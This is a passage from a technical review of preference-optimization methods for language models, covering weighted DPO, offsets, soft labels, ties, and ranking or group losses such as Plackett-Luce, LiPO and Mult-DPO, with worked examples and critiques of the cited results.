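A weight can change the final model, even though it doesn't move the target for a single pair, because all the pairs share the same parameters. If some pairs favor short answers and others favor detailed ones, the weights help determine which style the model learns. Weights can also reverse a majority. Suppose that A beats B in 60% of labels, but the people who prefer B feel strongly enough that their labels get a weight of 2 instead of 1. The weighted totals are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so the model learns to prefer B. A developer might want that, but the result no longer represents the share of people who prefer each answer.

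### Multi-level DPO

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, use weighted pairs to train a judge, a language model that reads a question and two answers and decides which answer is better. They call the method Multi-level DPO (M-DPO). Liu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated method for conversations with several turns. The chosen and rejected responses in *GFRIEND* are written judgments, so the results measure accuracy at judging and don't show how well a chat model would answer users.

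The method is meant for fields such as medicine and law, where labelled comparisons are scarce. It gets several training pairs out of each labelled comparison:

1. Fine-tune the model on questions with written-out reasoning.
2. For each labelled pair of answers, have the model write several judgments, using different prompts, random seeds and temperatures. Each judgment contains reasoning and a choice, and the model doesn't see the label.
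3. Give each judgment a score based on its perplexity.
4. Sort the judgments into four levels, according to whether the choice was correct and whether the score is above a threshold.
5. Pair every correct judgment with every incorrect one.
6. Train on these pairs with a DPO loss that gives more weight to pairs whose levels are further apart.

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was while writing. For a judgment of T tokens c₁ to c_T, it is

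$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(c_t \mid c_{<t})\Big), \qquad \mathrm{score} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}}{\tau}\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. The setting τ controls how quickly the score falls. With τ = 5, a perplexity of 1.5 gives a score of 0.74 and a perplexity of 4 gives 0.45. Zhao and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 in their worked example, which would put these two judgments on opposite sides. (Perplexity is never below 1, so τ matters a good deal. With τ = 1, no score could exceed 0.37.)

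Each level has a number, g⁺ for correct judgments and g⁻ for incorrect ones:

| Level | Choice | Score | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong accept | correct | above threshold | 2 |
| Weak accept | correct | below threshold | 1 |
| Weak reject | incorrect | below threshold | −1 |
| Strong reject | incorrect | above threshold | −2 |

A strong reject is thus a judgment in which the model was confident and wrong. The weight in the loss is

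$$w(g^+, g^-) = \log\!\big(1+\exp(\alpha\,\lvert g^+-g^-\rvert)\big)$$

where α sets how strongly the weight responds to the gap. With α = 1, gaps of 2, 3 and 4 give weights of 2.13, 3.05 and 4.02.

Suppose the model writes five judgments on one comparison, two correct and three incorrect. They form 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. (The paper writes this number as "3 choose 2", which is 3, but its total of six is right.) If one correct judgment is strong and the other weak, and one of the incorrect judgments is strong and the other two are weak, the pairs are:

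| Chosen | Rejected | Number of pairs | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong accept | Strong reject | 1 | 4 | 4.02 |
| Strong accept | Weak reject | 2 | 3 | 3.05 |
| Weak accept | Strong reject | 1 | 3 | 3.05 |
| Weak accept | Weak reject | 2 | 2 | 2.13 |

Each correct judgment appears in three pairs. The weights in those pairs add up to 10.1 for the strong accept and 7.3 for the weak one, so at the start of training the strong accept gets about 1.4 times the upward push that the weak one gets. Plain DPO would push both up equally. If all five judgments were correct, or all five wrong, no pairs could be formed and the comparison would contribute nothing to training.

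### Judging accuracy from 3,000 comparisons

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 comparisons from a public dataset of 80,000. For the medical test, they used 3,000 comparisons built from online medical consultations and held back another 500. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge picked the better answer:

| Judge | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical |
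|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| ArmoRM | 62.8 | 50.1 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| GenRM | 75.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| GFRIEND | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models and judges, GFRIEND scored 80.4 against 75.0 for GenRM, another judge that writes its decisions as text. On UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, it led GenRM by less than half a point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the paper doesn't list GenRM among the models trained on the same 3,000 samples. GFRIEND's lead over GPT-4o on the medical data is also small, and with 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

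The comparison with reward models is harder to interpret because the Bradley-Terry reward model did worse than chance on two of the tests. Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%, but the model scored 46.7% and 44.2%. Reversing all its choices on PKU-SafeRLHF would have given 55.8%, which is higher than ArmoRM's score. Zhao and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models from Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, and all of them scored below 50% on both tests. Such a consistent result suggests a systematic problem with the baseline, perhaps a fault in the setup or a feature of the training data that predicts the opposite label on these tests, so a large lead over it means little.

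### What the levels add

The evidence for the weighting itself comes from an ablation, in which Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.6 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 68.5 |
| GFRIEND with ordinary DPO instead of M-DPO | 66.2 |
| GFRIEND without sampled reasoning | 67.9 |
| Full GFRIEND | 83.9 |

The table doesn't include the test set's name, but it was probably the medical one, because 51.6, 68.5 and 83.9 with the decimals dropped match the medical scores of the untrained model, the reward model and GFRIEND. If so, the evidence that preference levels help comes from one specialized test with 500 questions.

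Replacing M-DPO with ordinary DPO lowered the score by 17.7 points, far more than chance could explain on a test of that size. The model also scored below the simple reward model, which is odd because the method still had all the sampled reasoning. Such a large effect is surprising because M-DPO changes so little. With α = 1, its largest weight is only 1.9 times its smallest. All the weights are above 2, but optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the loss, so their overall size shouldn't matter much either. The version without sampled reasoning is also puzzling, since the levels come from the perplexity of sampled judgments and it is unclear what would replace them.

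A better test would shuffle the same weights randomly among the same pairs. If the gain remained, the levels would not be the cause. Zhao and colleagues mention a comparison with fixed weights, but their ablation table has no such row. They repeated the full method on the three other base models, with 70.5% to 73.2% accuracy on UltraFeedback. This shows that the full method works on more than one model, but each run includes both the sampling and the weights.

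The levels also capture less than their names suggest. Strong and weak accepts are never paired with each other, so no example trains the model to prefer a confident correct judgment to a hesitant one. The two differ only in how strongly training pushes each away from the incorrect judgments. A loss that ranks graded groups could compare the levels directly. The four levels also don't produce four distinct weights, because a gap of 3 covers two different combinations.

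Perplexity measures the model's confidence in its own wording, not how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. A judge model can confidently choose A over B because A is longer, and it can write hesitantly about a comparison that every doctor would find obvious. Zhao and colleagues argue that with many samples, correct and confident reasoning is more likely to draw on real knowledge, but their own example gives some reason for doubt. The fine-tuned model's judgment, which explained its choice in detail, scored 0.80. The original model declined to choose on the same question, and its output still scored 0.72, well above the threshold.

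M-DPO also gives the most weight to correct judgments that the model is already likely to write. Jiang and colleagues applied the opposite reasoning to tokens, giving extra weight to unlikely ones because the model has yet to learn them.

An appendix to *GFRIEND* offers a proof that M-DPO recovers the true preferences with unlimited data because its weights are positive and bounded. The proof assumes that labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In M-DPO's data, however, a correct judgment is always preferred to an incorrect one, so the labels never vary and no finite margin minimizes the loss. The weights affect how fast the margins grow, but the proof gives no reason to expect the final margins to match the preference levels.

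### Offsets from score gaps

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) puts the preference strength inside the logistic function as an offset, Δ. Its method, ODPO, has a simple probabilistic justification. If we add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side) to each response's implicit reward, the chosen response still has the higher reward with probability σ(m), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. ODPO maximizes the probability that the chosen response leads by more than Δ, which is σ(m − Δ).

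They set the offset to a multiple of the log of the gap between the two responses' scores. When the multiple is 1, the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = \log\!\big(1 + (s_w - s_l)\,e^{-m}\big)$$

where s_w and s_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Once the margin is large, the pull is almost proportional to the score gap, so ODPO then behaves like DPO with the gap as a weight.

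The logarithm is negative for gaps below 1, which are common in the paper's main experiment. The task is again to continue film reviews positively with GPT-2-large. The scoring gives negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. A pair with one of each has a gap of at least 1 and an offset between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews with the same sentiment have a gap of at most 0.5 and an offset of at most −0.69. ODPO therefore requires slightly more separation than DPO when the sentiments differ and much less when they agree, and it can tolerate the wrong order in a close pair. Part of its benefit may come from reducing the influence of near-ties, which a filter could also do.

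Amini and colleagues compared the reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They trained models with each method at many values of β and calculated each method's share of the best trade-offs between reward and divergence. ODPO accounted for all of them with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and all with 10,000. In a second task, reducing toxic text from a 2.7-billion-parameter model, DPO barely helped with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut toxicity by almost half. With 10,000 pairs the two methods were much closer. In both tasks the offsets came from the same kind of classifier score used to measure success, so the preference strengths were about as reliable as they could be.

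Human grades gave weaker results. People rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and the offset was the log of the difference in ratings. A difference of one point gives an offset of 0, which is ordinary DPO, and a difference of six points gives 1.79. When GPT-4 compared summaries from ODPO and DPO, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. Each figure is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%. The average of 53.6% is a slight lead that could be due to chance.

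How the gap is scaled also affects the result. On the film reviews, ODPO with the log of the gap reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while with the raw gap it reached the same reward at a divergence of about 1. Both versions still beat DPO.

### Probabilities as labels

A soft label has a clearer meaning than an offset. If seven out of ten raters prefer a response, p is 0.7 and the target margin is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) nevertheless reports that training toward these targets often worked worse than ignoring them. The paper proposes multiplying the margin by 2p − 1 instead:

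$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

This loss, called geometric DPO (GDPO), takes the preference probability p but uses it more like a weight on the pair. At the start of training, when the margin m is 0, its gradient weight is (2p − 1)/2, or p − 0.5, the same as for an ordinary soft label. The two losses then diverge. For a near-tie with p = 0.55, the soft label's target margin is 0.2, so at a margin of 0.5 its gradient weight is −0.07, which reduces the margin. GDPO's weight at that point is 0.05, which still increases it. When p = 0.5, the pair contributes no gradient under GDPO.

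The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with a larger version supplying the probabilities. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against reference answers from that larger model:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Everyday plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 |
| DPO, binary labels | 16.9 | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
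| DPO, soft labels | 17.2 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| GDPO | 19.3 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 |

GDPO did best on every task, beating DPO by 2 to 3 points. Applying the same change to IPO and to another DPO variant also helped. Ordinary soft labels did worse than binary ones on three of the four tasks. The gap was largest on the plans, where many labels showed only moderate confidence. The same large model supplied the labels and judged the results, so some of GDPO's lead could reflect that model's biases.

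The paper's explanation is that predicting preferences and writing well are different goals. On the plans, DPO with soft labels was on average the best at predicting which of two answers the labeller would prefer. DPO with binary labels was 94.0% accurate on answers like those in training but only 61.6% accurate on pairs that included GPT-4's answers, yet it wrote better plans than the soft-label version. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the soft-label loss recovered the preferences accurately, but the trained policy's most probable action stayed in a low-reward region where the original data were dense.

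That example is limited evidence against soft labels because its formula for the final policy fixes β at 1. With accurate rewards, a smaller β would move more probability to the good actions. Soft labels keep margins finite, so they may just need a smaller β than binary labels do. The paper tuned β for its own method, GDPO, which worked best on the plans at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The results are good evidence for GDPO as tuned, but they don't show whether well-tuned soft labels would do as well.

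### Ties

When a rater can't choose between two responses, developers often discard the pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the example of the Llama 3 models, whose developers kept only pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better". To use the ties instead, Chen and colleagues took two statistical models, from 1967 and 1970, that treat a tie as a third possible outcome.

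The Rao-Kupper model assumes that people can't perceive differences below some threshold a. A response wins only if it leads by more than that:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-a), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-m-a), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$$

For clear preferences, this is exactly ODPO with the same offset for every pair. The offset then represents the smallest difference a rater would notice.

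The Davidson model starts from a different requirement. The ratio of wins to losses should depend only on the two responses' rewards, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model, whatever the number of ties. It makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of winning and losing:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(\text{win})$$

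Here ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means ν = 1 in the Davidson model and a = log 3, or about 1.1, in the Rao-Kupper model. The models then agree at a margin of 0 but differ elsewhere:

| Margin | Model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
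| 2 | Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 5 | Rao-Kupper | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Davidson | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The training loss is the negative log probability of the labeled outcome, either a win or a tie. A tie pulls the margin toward zero, whether the margin is positive or negative. At a margin of 0.5, the gradient weight on a tied pair is −0.19 in the Rao-Kupper version and −0.06 in the Davidson version. Ordinary DPO, which must treat one response as the winner, would push the two responses further apart with a weight of 0.378.

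Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization. For Chinese-to-English translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000 of each. For summarization, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as the tie.

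Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered performance at nearly every distance from the reference model. When the ties were added using the two new losses instead, the model's best performance was about the same as that of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the model reached it while staying closer to the reference model.

On new translation pairs at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave ties an average margin of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it usually assigned a near-certain preference to one of two equally good translations. The Rao-Kupper version, which was also trained on ties, gave them an average margin of 0.0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. As a classifier, it recognized 72% of ties and 75% of clear preferences, compared with 33% and 87% for ordinary DPO. However, no person labeled these ties, and for translation the metric that defined them also measured the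 final quality. Ties that human raters report may be less uniform, since some will reflect inattention and others a real conflict between accuracy and style.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The methods so far come from separate papers with different models and data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares several of them on UltraFeedback: DPO with no offset, with a fixed offset of 1, with an offset equal to the recorded score gap, and with the gap as a weight outside the logarithm. It adds a method that infers offsets during training from labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. This method was more accurate at predicting labels on pairs with small score gaps, but its accuracy dropped on pairs with large gaps. An overall average would hide that trade-off. Prediction accuracy was also a poor guide to writing quality in the soft-label experiments.

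More recent methods learn the strength of each pair during training. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Ada-DPO, which learns a scale s for each comparison, divides the margin by it and multiplies the loss by it. The two factors cancel in the gradient, leaving a weight of σ(−m/s). Every pair starts with a margin of zero and therefore a weight of one half, and a larger scale makes the weight fall more slowly as the margin grows. At a margin of 3, the weight is 0.05 if s = 1 and 0.27 if s = 3. The 2026 paper combines a learned scale for each prompt with offsets based on preference strength. It also identifies a risk that differences in response length can change the learned scale even when preference strength stays the same.

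In α-DPO, the offset depends on how the policy and the reference model currently differ, so no one has to supply a grade. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β still multiplies the gradient of this loss, as it does in many other DPO variants. Changing β therefore changes the size of each update as well as the meaning of the margin. To compare weights, offsets and soft labels fairly, researchers would have to tune β and the learning rate separately for each.

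Weights can represent things other than preference strength. Weighted Preference Optimization, which *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes, bases them on the current policy to reduce the mismatch between a fixed dataset and the model's current outputs. The gradient computation has to treat these weights as constants, or the model could lower its loss by shrinking them instead of learning the preferences. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses weights to guard against bad labels. It measures agreement between the model and the annotator on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 means the model confidently contradicts the label. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to these contradicted pairs, which is a mistake if the label is wrong.

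Using a single weight for these purposes can undermine one of them. For example, if the model disagrees with a pair graded as a strong preference, the pair should get a high weight if the grade is right and a low weight if the label is wrong.

### Where the grades come from

Graded labels can come from people, models or rules, and they don't all measure the same thing. Amini and colleagues note that the Llama 2 developers asked raters to choose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". These ratings measure how large a difference people perceive, whereas a share of votes measures how many people agree. If everyone slightly prefers A to B, A's vote share is 100% even though the perceived difference is small, so the two kinds of label would give the pair very different targets. A vote share works naturally as a soft label, while a perceived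 difference is better suited to a weight or an offset.

Small panels make vote shares unreliable. With five raters, a true share of 80% has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the observed share can easily be 60% or 100%. Ratings are noisy too. If two summaries are equally good and each rating includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, their ratings will differ by 1.1 points on average, so a developer who treats that difference as preference strength will train on noise.

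Language-model raters are cheaper than human raters, and a developer can read a probability directly from the model's tokens. In the soft-label experiments, researchers asked a model which of two outputs was preferable, then averaged over both orders to reduce bias toward the first or second position. On the original versions of three popular datasets, most of these probabilities were between 0.95 and 1. People can be much less sure, and the raters in the 2023 DPO experiments often disagreed about which summary was better. The pairs were different, so this doesn't prove that the model was overconfident, but it is a reason to check. A developer can take pairs where the model gives one response about an 80% chance of being preferred and see whether people choose that response about 80% of the time.

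Reward-model scores have no natural unit. The average gap was about 0.02 in most of Huang and Goyal's datasets and about 3.5 in some datasets that Pan and colleagues built with a different reward model. ODPO's formula would turn these gaps into offsets of −3.9 and 1.25, though there is no evidence that the preferences in Huang and Goyal's data were that much weaker. Doubling every score adds 0.69 to every offset. Scores therefore need to be rescaled, preferably against a sample of human judgments, before they can measure preference strength. Even rescaled scores are an imperfect guide, since the score gap only partly predicted which of Huang and Goyal's datasets would improve a model most.

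Rules give the most consistent grades where they apply. The work on instruction hierarchies trains a model to obey higher-priority instructions when instructions conflict, and it sets each offset by their priority levels. Raters don't have to estimate how strong each preference is, and the same conflict always gets the same offset. But the rule reflects how much the developer wants the hierarchy to matter, and it doesn't measure how much worse one reply was than another.

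## Learning from rankings and graded groups

A weight, an offset or a soft label still applies to one pair at a time. A developer who has several scored responses to a prompt can instead train on the whole list with a single loss. Most of these losses start from the Plackett-Luce model.

### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of K responses as K − 1 choices. A rater picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until only one is left. At every step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If y₁ is the top response and y_K the lowest, the probability of the whole ranking is

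$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp r(x,y_j)}$$

With two responses there is only one choice, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

Rafailov and colleagues derived a DPO loss from this model in an appendix to their 2023 paper, using the same substitution as for pairs. They replaced each reward with β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The second term multiplies every exponential by the same factor, Z(x)^β, which cancels in each fraction. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss is

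$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp \hat r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp \hat r(x,y_j)}\right]$$

Suppose three responses have implicit rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and the rater ranks them in that order. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37. The first choice has probability 2.72/5.37 = 0.506 and the second 1.65/2.65 = 0.622. The ranking therefore has probability 0.506 × 0.622 = 0.315, and the loss is 1.154.

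Ordinary DPO would split the ranking into three pairs with margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. Their losses are 0.474, 0.474 and 0.313, a total of 1.261. Adding the losses treats the three comparisons as independent, which they aren't. With these rewards, independent comparisons would form a cycle 21% of the time, and no ranking can contain a cycle. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) argues that pairwise training is statistically less efficient for this reason. This difference matters when data is limited. With unlimited rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model, the pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses recover the same rewards, because the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models give the same probability that one response ranks above another.

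The two losses also distribute their pushes differently. The table takes seven responses at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, and gives each response's push as a share of the total upward push:

| Rank | All pairs | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50% | +38% |
| 2 | +33% | +30% |
| 3 | +17% | +22% |
| 4 | 0% | +11% |
| 5 | −17% | −4% |
| 6 | −33% | −26% |
| 7 | −50% | −70% |

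The ranking loss applies most of its downward push to the last-ranked response, which is passed over in all six choices and has only one competitor in the final choice. This could be a drawback with very large samples, where Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring response was a poor one to train against.

A ranking makes the loss consistent across responses and puts several contrasts into one update. At each choice, the loss pushes down the highest-scoring remaining alternative the most, so moving the top response above one weak alternative does little to reduce the loss. But a ranking omits the distance between neighbours. If the answers about the blue sky rank A, B, C, the ranking doesn't show that B is almost as good as A and that C is wrong.

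### Losses that use scores and positions

Early list methods differ in whether they account for how much better one response is than another. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes RRHF, which adds a penalty whenever a worse response has a higher average log-probability per token than a better one. The penalty does not account for the size of the difference in quality. PRO uses the Plackett-Luce formula without a reference model and rescales the log-probabilities by the gaps between reward-model scores.

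*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) connected these methods to learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. In the paper's example, the Plackett-Luce loss treats a list with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

Their own method, LiPO-λ, returns to pairs but weights each by its place in the list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

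Here ψ is a response's score between 0 and 1, and τ is its position when the current policy orders the list by implicit reward. The weight Δ is how much discounted cumulative gain would change if the two responses swapped places. Discounted cumulative gain is a standard measure for search results that gives the most credit for putting good items near the top.

If the policy correctly orders three responses with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights, using base-2 logarithms, are 0.40 for best against worst, 0.17 for best against middle and 0.04 for middle against worst. If the policy instead ranks the middle response first, the weight for best against worst drops to 0.10 and the weight for middle against worst rises to 0.17. The weights therefore change during training as the policy reorders the responses, even though the scores stay fixed.

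The experiments gave every method the same lists. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a larger model estimated the chance of each response beating each other one. A response's score was its average chance of winning. Pairwise DPO trained on all the pairs. The table gives win rates against the reference texts, first according to the model that labeled the data and then according to PaLM 2, a separate Google model:

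| Loss | Reddit summaries, labeling model | Reddit summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, labeling model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

With the same responses and labels, the ranking loss was no better than pairwise DPO. This is the most direct evidence that a joint likelihood adds little by itself. The paper also calls this baseline PRO, but unlike PRO, it uses a reference model and has no rescaling. LiPO-λ did best, though with PaLM 2 as the judge, the difference on summaries was small, about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

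Human raters also favored LiPO-λ. When shown one summary from each method, they chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, pairwise DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce DPO's 16%. On dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%, and the rest were ties. For an 11-billion-parameter model, with PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ led pairwise DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

Some of the gain comes from the scores, which the other two losses ignore, so the gain doesn't show that a loss has to use a whole list. An ablation is a better test. Removing either the score factor or the position factor from the weight lowered performance, which suggests that the positions contribute. A further test used human rankings of three responses, and LiPO-λ won 27.1% against 25.5% for pairwise DPO, a difference that means little with only 155 test prompts.

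The loss that Haldar and colleagues propose, f-RPO, uses the responses' ranks but not their scores. It treats most responses as both better and worse examples, in proportions that depend on rank. With five responses, the third has a weight of 0.20 as a better response and 0.13 as a worse one, while the last appears only as a worse one. Models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters consistently ordered and wrote responses better when trained with either of two versions of this loss than with Plackett-Luce DPO. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, also replace the Plackett-Luce model with other statistical models of choice, within a framework that includes DPO as a special case.

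### A target probability for every response

Sun and colleagues put the distances between responses into the target itself. Their listwise DPO converts the implicit rewards into probabilities over the N sampled responses and trains these to match a target distribution p:

$$P_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp \hat r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp \hat r(x,y_j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x)\log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

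Each criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty, has its own target, and the training target is the weighted average of these. The weights form a vector λ, which is unrelated to the λ in LiPO. Suppose the targets for three responses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for helpfulness, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for honesty. Equal weights produce 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the implicit rewards are again 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the policy's probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Training then lowers the first probability and raises the other two, until the first two responses have equal implicit rewards and the third response's is 0.69 lower.

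Results depend heavily on how sharply the target separates the responses. Liu, Qin and colleagues tested a loss of the same form, using each response's average win rate divided by the total as its target. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it had a win rate of 58.6% on summaries and 28.9% on dialogue, far below pairwise DPO. Such targets barely separate the best responses. Even if the labeling model ranks eight responses with complete certainty, the best response's target is only 1.15 times that of the second-best, which corresponds to a margin of just 0.14. Sun and colleagues don't specify how they turned UltraFeedback's ratings into probabilities, so it is hard to tell why the same form of loss worked for them.

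Their lead of 1 to 5 points over DPO could come from the list or from the mixing of criteria. Further runs on their smallest Llama model help to separate the two. The average covers six benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions) and WSC273 (working out what a pronoun refers to):

| Training of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Average | ARC | WSC273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7 | 40.4 | 71.4 |
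| Listwise, one criterion at a time | 45.5 to 45.8 | 48.8 to 49.3 | 70.3 to 71.1 |
| Listwise, equal mixture | 46.2 | 45.6 | 75.1 |
| Listwise, learned mixture | 46.8 | 48.8 | 75.1 |

Most of the gain over DPO appears with a single criterion, so mixing criteria can't be the main source of the gain. The equal mixture raises the average by about half a point, with a gain of 4 points on WSC273 and a loss of more than 3 on ARC. WSC273 has only 273 questions, so 4 points is about 11 questions.

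The comparison with DPO may also favor the listwise loss. The paper doesn't explain how its authors chose the DPO pairs. If they used one pair per prompt, as is common with UltraFeedback, listwise training used more responses and ratings than DPO did. Training DPO on all pairs would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra data.

The learned mixture depends little on what was learned. Sun and colleagues fitted a formula with 15 coefficients to just five scores, all from the same benchmarks they then used to report the result. They used the formula to choose among ten random mixtures, but its predictions were so similar that each mixture had between an 8% and 11% chance of being chosen. Since the loss is linear in λ, sampling mixtures at random has the same average effect as training on the average mixture, which was about 20%, 23%, 32% and 25%, close to equal weights. The extra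 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

They also state that users can adjust λ after training. The loss doesn't make this possible, because the policy receives the prompt but not λ. A developer who wants a different trade-off would have to train another model or add λ to the prompt.

### Groups with no order inside them

Combining criteria always produces an order, even when the criteria disagree about which response is better. A developer can instead leave those responses unordered. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) does this for responses scored by several automatic checks, and models all the remaining comparisons in a group as one event.

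Leaving responses unordered is even more natural when the labels are grades. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) develops a loss for this case in recommender systems, where a language model reads a user's history or a conversation and ranks films or books. Users like several items and ignore many others, so every liked item should rank above every ignored one, but the data contain no order within either set.

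Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that all the good items rank above all the bad ones is exactly the sum of the probabilities of every ranking in which they do. The sum doesn't need separate terms for the orders of the bad items, because their probabilities add up to 1, but it does need one for each of the k! orders of k good items, or about 3.6 million terms for ten items. Zhu and colleagues show that an equivalent formula needs only 2^k terms, though that number still doubles with every extra good item.

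They replace the exact probability with a simpler one. Imagine drawing k items at random in proportion to exp(r̂), but returning each to the pool before the next draw. The replacement is the probability that these draws produce each good item exactly once and no bad item. Apart from a constant, the resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mult}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{good}} \hat r_i \;+\; k\,\log\!\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{all}} \exp \hat r_j$$

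Returning items to the pool assigns some probability mass to repeated draws, so this probability is never higher than the exact one. Training therefore minimizes an upper bound on the exact loss. If A is the sum of exp(r̂) over the good items and B the sum over the bad ones, the two losses differ by at most (k − 1) log(1 + A/B).

In the earlier example, if the responses with implicit rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 are good and the one at 0 is bad, the exact probability is 0.540, the sum of 0.315 for one order of the good responses and 0.225 for the other. The replacement gives 2 × 0.506 × 0.307 = 0.311. The exact loss is 0.616 and the approximate loss is 1.167, a difference of 0.55, which is within the limit of 1.68. The limit grows as training raises A relative to B, so the approximation's guarantee is weakest when the groups are well separated. Adding bad items that are plausible under the policy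 raises B and lowers the limit.

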